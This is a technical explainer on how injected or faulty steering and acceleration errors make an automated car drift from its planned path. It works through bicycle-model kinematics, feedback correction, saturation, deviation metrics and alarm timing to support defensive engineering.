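# Injected steering and acceleration errors in autonomous driving: measuring and limiting deviation from the planned path

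## What lies between a driving policy and the wheels?

An automated driving system sends a car steering and acceleration commands many times a second to keep it on a planned path. In most current systems a learned model, the driving policy, turns data from cameras and other sensors into that plan, or directly into the commands. If something alters the commands on their way to the wheels, or makes the policy compute wrong ones, the car leaves its path. An attacker may do this deliberately, engineers do it to test how the car responds, and a failing component can do it by accident. How far the car strays depends on the size and timing of the error, and on which other components are between the policy and the wheels.

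An example car drives along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Its wheelbase, the distance between its axles, is 2.8 m, and it is 1.8 m wide in a 3.6 m lane. Centred in the lane, it has 0.9 m of free space on each side, a distance it travels forwards in less than 0.04 s.

### One command, from image to wheel

Suppose the road bends gently, with a radius of 1,000 m. The policy turns a camera image into a planned trajectory, which is the curve the car should follow and the time at which it should reach each point. For example, *SteerVLA* (2026), a driving model built on a vision-language network and tested in the CARLA simulator, produces two sets of points, called waypoints. Points a quarter of a second apart set the target speed, and points one metre apart along the path guide the steering. For the example car, travelling at 25 m/s, the timed points would be 6.25 m apart.

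A tracking controller then compares the car's actual motion with the trajectory and computes commands that shrink the difference. SteerVLA uses PID controllers for this, the workhorse of control engineering, which add up weighted terms for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The steering angle that the bend calls for comes from simple geometry. The kinematic bicycle model merges the two wheels of each axle into one and gives

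$$\tan\delta = \frac{L}{R},$$

where δ is the angle of the front wheels, L the wheelbase and R the radius of the curve. With L = 2.8 m and R = 1,000 m, δ is 0.0028 radians, or 0.16 degrees. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models*, use the same model for a car with a 2.9 m wheelbase and let its wheels turn by up to 0.6 radians. On that scale the motorway bend needs less than half a per cent of the available steering.

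The command still has to reach the hardware. In openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system for existing cars, the software first expresses a command in general terms. Separate code for each car brand then converts it into messages for the CAN bus, the shared network that connects a car's electronic units, as comma.ai's documentation explains in *What is a car port?*. Some cars accept a steering angle, while others accept only a steering torque, according to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*. In cars that accept only torque, a further feedback loop must compare the measured angle with the desired one and adjust the torque. The actuators, which are the electric steering motor, the drivetrain and the brakes, then carry out the command.

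openpilot has one more component in this stretch. A small interface device, the panda, connects the software to the car, and its firmware blocks any command outside a predefined range. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, rebuilt this check for their simulations, with acceleration confined to between −3.5 and 2 m/s².

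The links run at different rates. SteerVLA queries its policy 20 times a second, so the example car would travel 1.25 m between two plans. openpilot's control loop has run 100 times a second, so the car would travel 0.25 m between two commands.

### Three ways to divide the work

Not every system contains all of these parts. A modular system separates perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers build and test each module against its own objective. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that this makes it far easier to trace a failure to its source than in an end-to-end system. The drawback is at the interfaces between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a planning module may work from delayed or simplified data and lose information that the original sensor stream contained.

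An end-to-end policy with direct control output removes the interfaces, so a single network turns the image into steering angle, throttle and brake. Early camera-to-steering networks worked this way, and *AppleVLM* (2026) cites the advantage that nobody has to design a controller. But the output is hard to check, because a steering angle of 0.16 degrees can be right on one stretch of road and wrong on the next. Guan and colleagues list weak interpretability, unstable actuation and difficult safety checks among the risks. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes each direct control output as confined to the hardware's physical range. At motorway speed this limit gives very little protection, since the correct command lies in a small part of that range and nearly all the rest would take the car off the road.

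The third design keeps the single learned policy but has it output waypoints, which a conventional controller then tracks. According to Guan and colleagues, waypoints have become the dominant interface in research. Software can check a trajectory for collisions, departures from the drivable area and discomfort before the car acts on it. But the controller can mask a poor policy, so Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report which controller they used.

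The two kinds of end-to-end policy differ less than they seem to, because control commands can be converted into waypoints. To evaluate direct-control policies on benchmarks that accept only waypoints, Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues ran the predicted commands through the bicycle model in half-second steps and used the resulting positions. A safety check could use the same calculation, but its accuracy would be limited by that of the vehicle model.

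Practice has only partly followed the research trend. openpilot's model used to predict where a human driver would be a little later, and a separate optimiser worked out a feasible way to get there. comma.ai first removed the steering optimiser from the running car. With *openpilot 0.10*, in 2025, it removed the optimiser from training too, and did the same for speed control in experimental mode. In version 0.11, a small network learns to predict actions directly by practising inside a much larger network that simulates driving. During this practice, comma.ai adds errors in steering, braking and response time so that the policy learns to recover from them. As a result, some of the error handling has moved from a component that engineers could inspect into the network's weights.

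In *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared a modular system and a direct-control policy with a hybrid they call a feature-fused agent. The hybrid's network receives eight numbers from conventional modules instead of an image, including the direction to the next waypoint, the speed and the previous command. It is in effect a learned tracking controller under a conventional planner.

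### Where an error can enter

An error can enter this chain at the sensor input, in the model's weights, in the plan or in the command.

| Entry point | Example | What could still detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | A pattern on the road shifts the lane lines that the network detects | An independent sensor; a command limit, if the reaction is violent; a driver |
| Model weights | The network responds wrongly to certain scenes | A check on the plan, if the design has one; an independent sensor; a command limit; a driver |
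| Plan | The trajectory changes between policy and controller | A plan check placed after the change; a command limit; a driver |
| Command | The steering value changes after the controller has computed it | A command limit placed after the change; a comparison of commanded and measured motion; feedback at the next step; a driver |

Every component after an early error can work perfectly and still carry the error forward. Chen and colleagues studied patterns that an attacker places on the road or on the back of the car ahead. If the patterns produce a wrong distance or lane line, the cruise control and lane-centring function respond correctly to a scene that does not exist. Automatic emergency braking can catch the camera's error only if it has its own sensor. In some cars it does, in others it depends on the same camera network, and in some it switches off when driver assistance is on, so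 Chen and colleagues simulated all three arrangements.

Much the same is true of faulty weights, whether they come from bad training or from tampering. A plan check will catch a trajectory that leaves the road, provided its information about the road doesn't come from the faulty network. It is less likely to catch a smooth, plausible trajectory into the wrong lane.

The tracking controller cannot correct a wrong plan, because it will follow that plan closely. The residual, the difference between the motion that a model of the car predicts and the motion that sensors measure, does not reveal the error either. The car moves as commanded, so the residual stays near zero.

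If the command is altered instead, the plan is still sound and a plan check finds nothing wrong, but the residual grows because the car turns when the controller commanded it to go straight. The residual must be computed from the command as the controller issued it. A monitor (a component that watches for broken rules and raises an alarm) that reads the altered command from the vehicle network would find the car behaving as expected. The two checks cover different parts of the chain, so a system with only one of them can miss errors in the part covered by the other.

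Even without a monitor, driving systems partly counteract altered commands. Wu and colleagues give three reasons. The policy or controller keeps correcting the steering from new observations. If an attacker controls only the steering, the system still controls the throttle and brakes and can slow the car. Many systems also smooth their commands by blending each new value with the previous one.

### What counts as an injected deviation

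An injected deviation is an error that an attacker or a deliberate test adds to steering or acceleration, either directly or through the policy. In the simplest case, the system computes a command u and the car receives u + d, where the size of d at each time step is at most ε, the attack budget. Wu and colleagues base this budget on either what the attacker can physically do or what is likely to escape a detector. In their study, the attacker can bias the system's output but cannot replace it.

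They add the error before the smoothing step, on a steering scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right):

$$a'_t = (1-\eta)\,(\Delta a_t + d_t) + \eta\,a'_{t-1}, \qquad |d_t| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here Δa is the adjustment that the policy computes, a′ is the command that reaches the steering, and η is the share of the old command kept in the new one. With η set to 0.9 and a time step of 0.1 s, a single injection of d shifts the command by 0.1d, and the shift then shrinks by 10% at each step. Smoothing only delays the effect of a steady injection, which after n steps has shifted the command by (1 − 0.9ⁿ)d if the policy does nothing to counter it. That is 65% of d after one second and 93% after two and a half.

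The same formula shows why a budget should be stated with its physical scale. Wu and colleagues' largest budget, ε = 1, lets the attacker move the steering by a tenth of its maximum in one step. On a car whose wheels turn by up to 0.6 radians, that is 0.06 radians, about twenty times the angle the example car needs for its 1,000 m bend. Their simulated car drove more slowly, at 16 m/s, and a real steering motor needs time to move, but budgets far below 1 can still matter at motorway speed.

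Random faults, wind and planning mistakes can also push a car off its path, but they differ from injected errors in where they act and in whether anything limits or directs them. A random fault is not directed at any outcome and has no set limit on its size. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) mentions uncommanded acceleration and significant braking lag among the defects already seen in production cars. With braking lag, the correct command takes effect late, but nothing is added to it. Wind acts on the body of the car and leaves every command unchanged. In a planning mistake, the commands faithfully follow a bad plan.

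A badly calibrated steering sensor, a steady crosswind and a cautious attacker could all produce the same slow drift, so it can be hard to identify the cause from the motion alone. But an attacker can choose the direction and timing of the errors. Random errors to left and right partly cancel, whereas an attacker can keep pushing the car towards a neighbouring one. The attacker that Wu and colleagues modelled interferes with the steering only during lane changes and overtaking, when the margin is smallest. Failure rates for parts can't be used to estimate how often such attacks will happen.

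Chen and colleagues specify each test injection by the variable it changes, the size of the error, the condition that triggers it and how long it lasts. They change the distance to the car ahead and the desired curvature, both outputs of the network itself, by amounts that real patterns caused in earlier research. The same four properties can describe experiments that alter commands after the policy and attacks that work through the model.

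### Why a driver counts, and when there is none

Every row of the table above includes a human driver, but only some cars have one. At Level 2 automation, where today's driver-assistance systems operate, the car controls both steering and speed. As part of the safety design, a person watches the road at all times and steps in when needed. In *Safety*, comma.ai states two main requirements for openpilot: the driver must be able to retake control immediately by braking or pressing a button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. An earlier post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, puts a third principle ahead of these, that the driver must always be paying attention. The company uses a camera to monitor this. Its *Limitations* page warns that unexpected steering may occur.

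The driver may not be able to correct a sudden steering error in time. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that everything depends on the supervisor being able to intervene effectively, which he calls easier said than done. comma.ai estimates that steering at the limit it follows moves a car 1 m sideways in 0.9 seconds, which is slightly more than the free space beside the example car. Chen and colleagues assume an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, in which the example car travels 62.5 m. A driver that slow would begin to correct only after the car had crossed the line. The same driver has a fair chance of correcting a gradual drift.

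At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over on request, which takes longer. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* summarises literature that suggests a buffer of 8 to 10 seconds, or 200 to 250 m for the example car. At Level 4 the car must reach a safe stop without help. There may be nobody on board, and a passenger in the back seat has no duty to watch and may have no pedals to use.

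A manufacturer therefore cannot reuse an assisted car's safety argument for a driverless car by simply removing the driver's role. Koopman and colleagues question the assumption that the vehicle will contain its worst malfunctions by itself, and they want the safety case to cover failures in the vehicle as well as in the automation. If a driverless car's steering departs from its commands, another component has to detect the error, and a fallback (a simpler controller or a stopping manoeuvre) has to take over while the car is still in its lane.

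## How does a small control error grow into a path deviation?

A fallback can keep the example car in its lane only if it takes over before the car drifts across the 0.9 m of space beside it. The time the car takes to drift that far depends on its speed, its wheelbase and the size of the steering error. The kinematic bicycle model, which gave the steering angle for the motorway bend, is enough for a first estimate.

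### From steering angle to sideways offset

The model describes the car by the position of the middle of its rear axle, along the road (x) and across it (y), and by its heading θ relative to the road. With speed v, front-wheel angle δ and wheelbase L, Mishra, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Joint Calibration of Steering Offset and Planar LiDAR Extrinsics*, write the rates of change as

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta.$$

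On a straight road the correct steering angle is zero. Suppose the front wheels point e radians to one side instead. For small angles, the sine and the tangent nearly equal the angle itself, so the heading changes at the constant rate ve/L. The sideways speed is v times the heading, which makes it v²et/L after t seconds. The sideways acceleration is therefore constant, and the offset grows with the square of time:

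$$a_y = \frac{v^2 e}{L}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{2}a_y t^2 = \frac{v^2 e\,t^2}{2L}.$$

In a gentle bend the same formulas give the offset from the curved path, with e as the difference from the correct angle.

If the example car's wheels are off by a constant 0.5 degrees (0.00873 radians) at 25 m/s, the car accelerates sideways at about 1.95 m/s². It uses up its 0.9 m margin after 0.96 s and is 0.97 m off its path after one second.

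| Steering error | Sideways acceleration | Offset after 1 s | Time to use up 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.39 m/s² | 0.19 m | 2.15 s |
| 0.25° | 0.97 m/s² | 0.49 m | 1.36 s |
| 0.5° | 1.95 m/s² | 0.97 m | 0.96 s |
| 1° | 3.90 m/s² | 1.95 m | 0.68 s |

The sideways deviation grows with the square of the time, so an error a quarter the size only doubles the time the car takes to reach the line. With a 0.5-degree error, the car covers 24 m before it reaches the line at any speed, so halving the speed also doubles the time. For a fixed steering angle, the sideways acceleration rises with the square of the speed. Åström and Murray (2019), in *Vehicle steering*, calculate that 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) produces 1.7 m/s² at 10 m/s in a car with a 3 m wheelbase. At 30 m/s it would produce 15 m/s², which is about one and a half times gravity and more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

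The 0.96 s slightly overstates the margin because it refers to the rear axle. The car has turned towards the line, so its front end is closer to the line than its rear axle. Åström and Murray's version of the model allows a reference point ahead of the rear axle, and with that point at the front axle the margin lasts only 0.86 s.

Ending the error early helps little unless the car's heading is also corrected. If the 0.5-degree error stops after half a second, the example car is only 0.24 m off its path, but it points 2.2 degrees away from it. Without a correction, the car keeps drifting at almost 1 m/s and reaches the line 1.17 s after the error began, about 0.2 s later than if the error had continued.

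Errors of this size also occur without an attacker. Mishra and colleagues found constant steering offsets of about 0.9 and 1.1 degrees on two warehouse robots. Staff at their company had been setting the straight-ahead position by eye. Such errors make the robots weave. An uncorrected 0.92-degree offset would move a vehicle with the example car's dimensions 0.9 m sideways in almost 12 s at 1.5 m/s, and in 0.7 s at 25 m/s.

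### Why an acceleration error leaves more time

Now suppose that the steering is correct but the car accelerates at an unwanted 2 m/s². It follows another car that holds a constant 25 m/s, with 30 m of spare gap between them. The gap shrinks by half the acceleration times the square of time, so it lasts for

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 30}{2}} \approx 5.5\ \text{s}.$$

By then the example car is driving at 36 m/s and hits the car ahead at a relative speed of 11 m/s. If the car ahead starts to brake at 4 m/s² when the error begins, the time to collision falls to 3.2 s.

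The unwanted accelerations are nearly equal in the two examples, 1.95 m/s² sideways and 2 m/s² forwards. The times differ because the car has 30 m of room ahead but only 0.9 m beside it. The steering error moves the car to the line in 0.96 s, and in that time the acceleration error closes less than a metre of the gap ahead.

Steering is also the more sensitive command at this speed. Half a degree is about 1.5% of a steering range of 0.6 radians, while 2 m/s² is the maximum acceleration that openpilot's safety check allows. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) likewise found that steering was the most vulnerable target in their simulations. They also introduced the time to hazard, which measures how long a defence has to react.

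### How much feedback can correct

The estimates so far assume that nothing corrects the steering. A tracking controller corrects it many times a second. The simplest kind steers against a deviation in proportion to its size, and the correction per unit of deviation is called the gain. How well this works depends on which deviation the controller measures.

*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) combines a planner that recomputes the trajectory from the car's actual position ten times a second with a faster controller that corrects only the heading, 100 times a second. If the fast controller were purely proportional, a constant steering error e would leave a constant heading error of e divided by the gain. With a gain of 0.74, the example car would point 0.67 degrees off its path and drift sideways at 0.29 m/s. The offset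 would grow at a constant rate instead of with the square of time, but the car would reach the line in a little over three seconds unless the planner corrected its position.

A controller that also steers against the offset can stop the drift. The car settles where the correction exactly cancels the error, which leaves an offset of

$$y_\infty = \frac{e}{k_p},$$

where k_p is the steering angle commanded per metre of offset. One of Åström and Murray's designs turns the wheels by 0.49 radians for each wheelbase of offset, or 0.175 radians per metre on the example car. A constant 0.5-degree error then leaves the car only 5 cm off its path. For gentle lane changes, however, they recommend a response ten times slower, which makes the gain a hundred times smaller. With that design the same error would leave an offset of 5 m, so the car would leave its lane even though its controller was working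 as designed.

A high gain has drawbacks. At an offset of 1 m, the high-gain controller would command 10 degrees of steering, which at 25 m/s would require four times the acceleration of gravity. High gains can also make a system oscillate. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) shows this with a simple process under proportional control. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the original error, but at a gain of 8 the process becomes unstable.

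Integral action removes the remaining offset without a higher proportional gain. It adds up the deviation over time and steers against the total. As long as any offset remains, the total and the correction keep growing, so the system can only come to rest at zero offset. Åström and Murray's proof doesn't require a linear system, but it does assume that the system comes to rest.

The accumulated offset on the way there has a fixed size. If the car starts on its path with no stored correction, then

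$$\int_0^\infty y\,dt = \frac{e}{k_i},$$

where k_i is the integral gain. With a gain of 0.01 radians per metre and second, the 0.5-degree error costs 0.87 metre-seconds. On the example car with the high proportional gain, this means that the car first settles about 5 cm off its path and then returns slowly, with about 2 cm left after 17 s. A larger integral gain works faster but brings back the risk of oscillation. In the first second, when an uncorrected car would reach the line, the proportional part has to do most of the work.

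The stored correction also causes a rebound. When a long injection ends, the integral term still keeps the wheels turned half a degree in the opposite direction, so the car starts to move to that side, as it would with an injected error of −0.5 degrees.

Integral action works best against errors that stay constant. *A review of path following control strategies for autonomous robotic vehicles* (2022) shows that it can completely reject a steady outside disturbance only on a straight path. On a curve, the sideways part of the disturbance changes with the direction of the path, so the stored correction is always slightly out of date. An attacker who keeps changing the injected error would create the same difficulty on a straight road.

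Another approach is to estimate a constant steering error and subtract it. Mishra and colleagues do this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that here weighs the motion predicted by the bicycle model against the motion measured by a laser scanner. The filter assumes that the steering offset changes only slowly. In tests with deliberately misaligned steering, the estimate was wrong by at most 0.27 degrees. That is close to the steering sensor's resolution of 0.25 degrees, but an error that size would still take the example car to the line in 1.3 s without feedback.

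### When the correction reaches its limit

Both proportional and integral control need enough available steering to cancel the error. The steering hardware may limit how much is available, but at motorway speed a deliberate cap more often does. *A Nonlinear Lateral Controller Design for Vehicle Path-following* (2022), for example, lowers the largest allowed feedback angle as speed rises so that sideways acceleration stays within a set maximum.

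Suppose the maximum sideways acceleration is 3 m/s². At 25 m/s, the example car's controller can then steer by at most 0.77 degrees. If an attacker adds 0.5 degrees after this cap, the controller can still cancel the error, but it has about a third of its steering left for bends, wind and everything else. An injection of 1 degree exceeds the cap. Even if the controller commanded its full correction at once, a sideways acceleration of 0.9 m/s² would remain, and the car would reach the line in 1.4 s. A higher gain would not help, because the controller is already commanding all the steering it is allowed.

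In this state, called saturation, the feedback loop is effectively broken. The integral term makes matters worse because it keeps adding up an error it can no longer reduce. Åström and Murray illustrate this windup with a simulated cruise control. A car driving at 20 m/s meets a hill so steep that the throttle reaches its limit. The car is back at its set speed 20 s later, but the stored correction keeps the throttle fully open, so the car goes well over that speed and takes another 15 s to settle. Anti-windup, which pulls the integral term back whenever the command exceeds the limit, removes the overshoot, but it cannot make up for the missing power on the hill or the missing quarter of a degree in the steering example.

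### Why smoothing does not limit the total effect

The command smoothing that Wu and colleagues describe works like a low-pass filter, which damps sudden changes and lets slow ones through. With their steering settings, a constant error added to the steering command still reaches 65% of its full size after ten steps, or one second. In the example car, a constant 0.5-degree error that enters before this smoothing produces an offset of 0.31 m in the first second instead of 0.97 m. The car still reaches the line after 1.5 s, just over half a second later than it would without smoothing.

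Smoothing doesn't reduce the total effect of a short injection either. A single-step error leaves a series of shrinking shifts in the command, and these add up to the full size of the error, so the final change in heading is the same as without smoothing. An error of 0.5 degrees for 0.1 s eventually turns the example car by 0.45 degrees, and the car then drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s until its heading is corrected. Repeated injections in the same direction add to this, even if each is small and every change in the command looks smooth.

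The controller's corrections usually pass through the same filter, so they are delayed too. A filter that keeps 90% of the old command at each step acts like a lag of about 0.95 s. With that lag, the high-gain controller that held the example car to within 5 cm would become unstable, and the car would weave more and more widely. The designer would have to reduce the gain on the offset, which lets a constant error push the car further out, or make the controller respond more strongly to heading. If the error enters after the smoothing, the filter delays only the correction.

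Wu and colleagues smooth the throttle and brakes less than the steering, keeping 70% of the previous command at each step. A constant error added to the throttle or brake command therefore reaches 66% of its full size after three steps, though the larger gap ahead of the car makes this shorter delay less serious.

### Where the simple model fails

The kinematic bicycle model assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Real tyres produce sideways force only when they point slightly away from their direction of travel, and beyond a certain angle the force stops growing. Polack and colleagues compared the simple model with a much more detailed car simulation on curves of constant radius. They concluded that the simple model holds while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. With μ = 1, a typical value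 for dry asphalt, the limit is 4.9 m/s², which the example car reaches at a steering angle of about 1.3 degrees. All four errors in the table above are within this limit.

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020), however, describes the model as accurate only at low speeds, because it leaves out the car's mass and the tyre forces. Most production cars understeer, meaning they turn less at speed than their wheel geometry suggests. A real car with a 0.5-degree error at 25 m/s would therefore probably accelerate sideways at somewhat less than the 1.95 m/s² calculated here, so the times are best read as cautious estimates.

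Adding tyre forces to the model improves its predictions, but they still become less accurate when the car corners hard. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, compared four such models with 45 minutes of recorded driving in an Audi A6. They reset each model to the car's measured state every 0.02 s and checked how well it predicted the next state. All four models predicted sideways speed less accurately on drives with peak sideways accelerations above 0.5g than on gentler drives. The average error of the simplest model, which assumes that tyre force grows in proportion to slip, rose from 0.020 to 0.038 m/s. The errors of the most accurate models rose from between 0.012 and 0.013 m/s to between 0.018 and 0.019 m/s. These errors are for a single step and would accumulate in a prediction over a whole second.

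The steering system also takes time to respond. In one example, Åström and Murray approximate this delay as a 0.1 s lag. With this lag, the example car with the 0.5-degree error would cross the line after 1.06 s instead of 0.96 s, but any correction would also be delayed. In cars that accept only a steering torque, even the steering angle is uncertain, because the same torque turns the wheels further when the resistance is low. *Robust Path Following Control for Vehicles with Uncertain Steering Resistance* (2026) treats this resistance as unknown and compensates for the resulting error. This reduced the tracking error considerably compared with conventional methods, though it was shown only in simulation.

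The estimate is least reliable when friction is low. On packed snow, with a friction coefficient of around 0.3, Polack and colleagues' limit falls to about 1.5 m/s², and the 0.5-degree example exceeds it. The front tyres may slide and turn the car less than predicted, or the rear tyres may lose their grip and the car may spin. The tyres can supply about 2.9 m/s² in total, and at 25 m/s the 1,000 m bend alone uses 0.6 m/s² of that. A controller, driver or fallback has only the rest available to correct the error.

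## How is deviation measured, and when is it too large?

The estimates so far describe a car that starts exactly on a straight path and drifts to one side. In a real test, the car also gets ahead of or behind schedule, the road bends, and the recording contains hundreds of positions. Engineers reduce the recording to a few numbers, and their choice affects which deviations they notice.

### The basic measures

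Each measure compares the car with a reference at the same moment. Let the car be at (x, y) with heading θ, and the reference at (x*, y*) with heading θ*. The displacement error is the straight-line distance between them:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-x^*)^2 + (y-y^*)^2}.$$

Research papers often call this the L2 error. Over N sampled moments it yields an average displacement error (ADE), a final displacement error (FDE) and a maximum error:

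$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_k, \qquad \text{FDE} = d_N, \qquad d_{\max} = \max_k d_k.$$

None of these has a direction. To recover it, the displacement can be split into an along-track part and a cross-track part:

$$e_{\text{along}} = (x-x^*)\cos\theta^* + (y-y^*)\sin\theta^*,$$

$$e_{\text{cross}} = -(x-x^*)\sin\theta^* + (y-y^*)\cos\theta^*.$$

A positive along-track error means the car is ahead of the plan, and a positive cross-track error means the car is to the left of the planned path. The squares of the two errors add up to d².

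The heading error is θ − θ*. At 25 m/s, each degree of heading error adds about 0.44 m/s to the example car's sideways speed. The steering-angle error, δ − δ*, is the error e in the earlier drift formulas. It appears before any of the other errors.

On a bend, the cross-track error depends on which point of the path it is measured from. Suppose a car follows a turn of 20 m radius perfectly but is 10 m behind schedule. Its cross-track error is 2.4 m when measured from the point where it should be by now, but zero when measured from the nearest point of the path. The nearest point is more useful for lane keeping. On the motorway bend of 1,000 m radius, the two measurements differ by only 5 cm.

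### One metre ahead and one metre sideways

If the example car is 1 m ahead of its plan, it reaches every point 0.04 s early, and a 30 m gap to the car in front shrinks to 29 m. If it is 1 m to the left, its side is 10 cm over the lane line. The displacement error is 1 m in both cases, so a threshold on that error cannot distinguish them. A threshold low enough to raise an alarm when the car's side reaches the line, 0.9 m, would also raise one whenever the car ran 0.036 s early.

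Along-track errors can also cause collisions. In a queue moving at 2 m/s with 1 m between bumpers, a car that is 1 m ahead of plan touches the one in front. It therefore makes sense to set the two limits separately, basing the sideways limit on the lane and the forward limit on the gap and the speed.

### How an average hides a drift

With a constant steering error of 0.5 degrees, the example car is 0.24, 0.97, 2.19 and 3.90 m off its path after 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 s. These errors average 1.83 m, so a test that accepts any average below 2 m would pass the car, even though it ends up more than a lane width off its path. The same test would fail a car that stayed in the middle of its lane but was always 2.1 m ahead of its planned position.

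Averages of this size are not unusual even without an attack. *MAPLE* (2026) lists average errors of 0.73 to 1.96 m for several driving policies, using the same sampling of every half second for two seconds. These policies were not all leaving their lanes, since a slightly different speed or a different but reasonable manoeuvre also produces an error of a metre or more. The average alone does not distinguish such a case from a car drifting into the next lane.

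The final error would reveal this drift, but it would miss a car that swerves over the line and returns before the end. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) placed the car's outline at each point planned by VaVAM, a policy built on a video-generating network, and checked whether it overlapped other road users. Overlaps were most common in the middle of the plans, rising from 1.2% of points at the start to 8.2% at 2.5 s, then falling to 3.5% at the end.

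The maximum error detects both the drift and the swerve, though a single bad position reading can inflate it. Distance measures don't show whether the motion is smooth, so *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) also tracks variation in curvature and steering jerk (how abruptly the steering changes).

### Which path is the reference?

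While the car is driving, the natural reference for measuring deviation is its planned trajectory. But a controller follows a corrupted plan as closely as a correct one, so if an attacker shifts the plan 1 m to the left, the tracking error can stay at zero while the car crosses the lane line.

A recording of a human driver is independent of the policy, but it is valid only near the states the human visited. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts openpilot to training in scenes reconstructed from real drives, points out that away from those states the recording describes a different position, time and traffic. Its training method therefore uses only the car's sideways position in the lane from the recording.

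Attack studies usually compare a policy's steering under attack with its own steering without the attack. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) altered camera images while a simulated car was driving, so they had no human steering to compare with. They used the same model's steering on unaltered images as the reference, assuming it was close to correct. That assumption is reasonable for attacks on the input, but if the fault is in the model's weights, the reference is wrong too.

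Engineers can compute such a clean counterfactual in two ways, which give different results. They can run a second simulation from the same start without the attack and measure the gap between the two cars. Or they can stay in the attacked run and compute at every step what the policy would have done with clean input. The second method isolates the error added at each step but omits the accumulated drift, because each new reference starts from the car's current position. With the first method, if the simulated traffic behaves randomly, two clean runs also drift apart, and engineers need repeated clean runs to measure by how much.

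In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested small robot cars at 1 to 2 m/s and measured steering deviation from the mean steering value of a complete unattacked run. The deviation was 0.72 on the robot's own steering scale when they altered the policy's output, and 0.27 when they projected false lane markings onto the floor. This reference is crude because a robot steering correctly round a bend also deviates from the mean of a whole run, so part of the measured deviation may be unrelated to the attack.

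On the road, a car has only the input it received, so without an independent source it cannot compute what it would have done with clean input. The lane can serve as the reference instead. For the example car, the remaining margin is 0.9 m minus its absolute offset from the lane centre, regardless of the plan. Like a plan check, this requires a sensor or map that the error has not affected. It also flags every intended lane change and does not measure speed, so it can supplement the tracking error but not replace it.

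### How early must an alarm come?

An alarm at 0.9 m comes when the car is already on the line. Suppose that T seconds pass between the alarm and the first effective correction, that the margin is m, and that the error accelerates the car sideways at a constant rate a. The car must then still be T seconds away from the line when the alarm comes, which puts the latest useful threshold at

$$y_{\text{alarm}} = \frac{a}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2m}{a}} - T\right)^2.$$

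If the response takes 0.5 s, the alarm for the 0.5-degree error has to come no later than 0.46 s after the error begins, when the example car is 0.21 m off its path.

Even this is too late, because the car would reach the line with a sideways speed of 1.9 m/s. Let the fallback cut off the injected error and steer back with a sideways acceleration b. A car at offset y has a squared sideways speed of 2ay and needs a further ay/b metres to stop moving sideways. It stays in its lane only if the correction begins no later than

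$$y_{\text{correct}} = \frac{m\,b}{a+b}.$$

With b = 3 m/s², the correction must begin at an offset of 0.55 m, which the car reaches at 0.75 s. The alarm must then come at 0.25 s, when the offset is 6 cm.

| Steering error | Latest alarm, sideways speed ignored | Latest alarm, sideways speed counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.53 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.25° | 0.36 m | 0.23 m |
| 0.5° | 0.21 m | 0.06 m |
| 1° | 0.06 m | none early enough |

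For the 1-degree error, the correction would have to begin within 0.45 s, which is less than the response time. An alarm based on offset cannot help there, so something has to limit the command itself. Human drivers are slower, with a reaction time of 2.5 s, so only steering errors below about 0.07 degrees leave them any time to correct, even ignoring the sideways speed.

A low threshold must also be high enough that ordinary tracking error, from sources such as gusts, bumps and inaccurate position measurements, rarely exceeds it. If this error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm and the car takes one independent reading per second, a 20 cm threshold causes a false alarm about once every four and a half hours of driving. With a 6 cm threshold, nearly a quarter of readings would trigger a false alarm. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, even the 20 cm threshold causes a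 false alarm every 22 s on average.

Offset alone is therefore a poor basis for a fast alarm. When the drifting car is 6 cm off its path, it already points 1.1 degrees away from the path and moves sideways at almost 0.5 m/s, while a car holding a steady 6 cm offset points along the path and has no sideways speed. A rule that combines offset with sideways speed can distinguish these cases, and comparing measured with predicted motion may reveal the error even sooner.

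### Does a small error on recorded drives mean safe driving?

Many published results on driving policies come from open-loop tests, in which the policy plans from recorded sensor data and software compares the plan with what the human driver did next. The policy does not control the car, so one bad plan cannot lead to a worse one. These tests are easy to run and repeatable, but most of the evidence suggests that developers can't rely on their displacement errors to predict safety in closed-loop driving.

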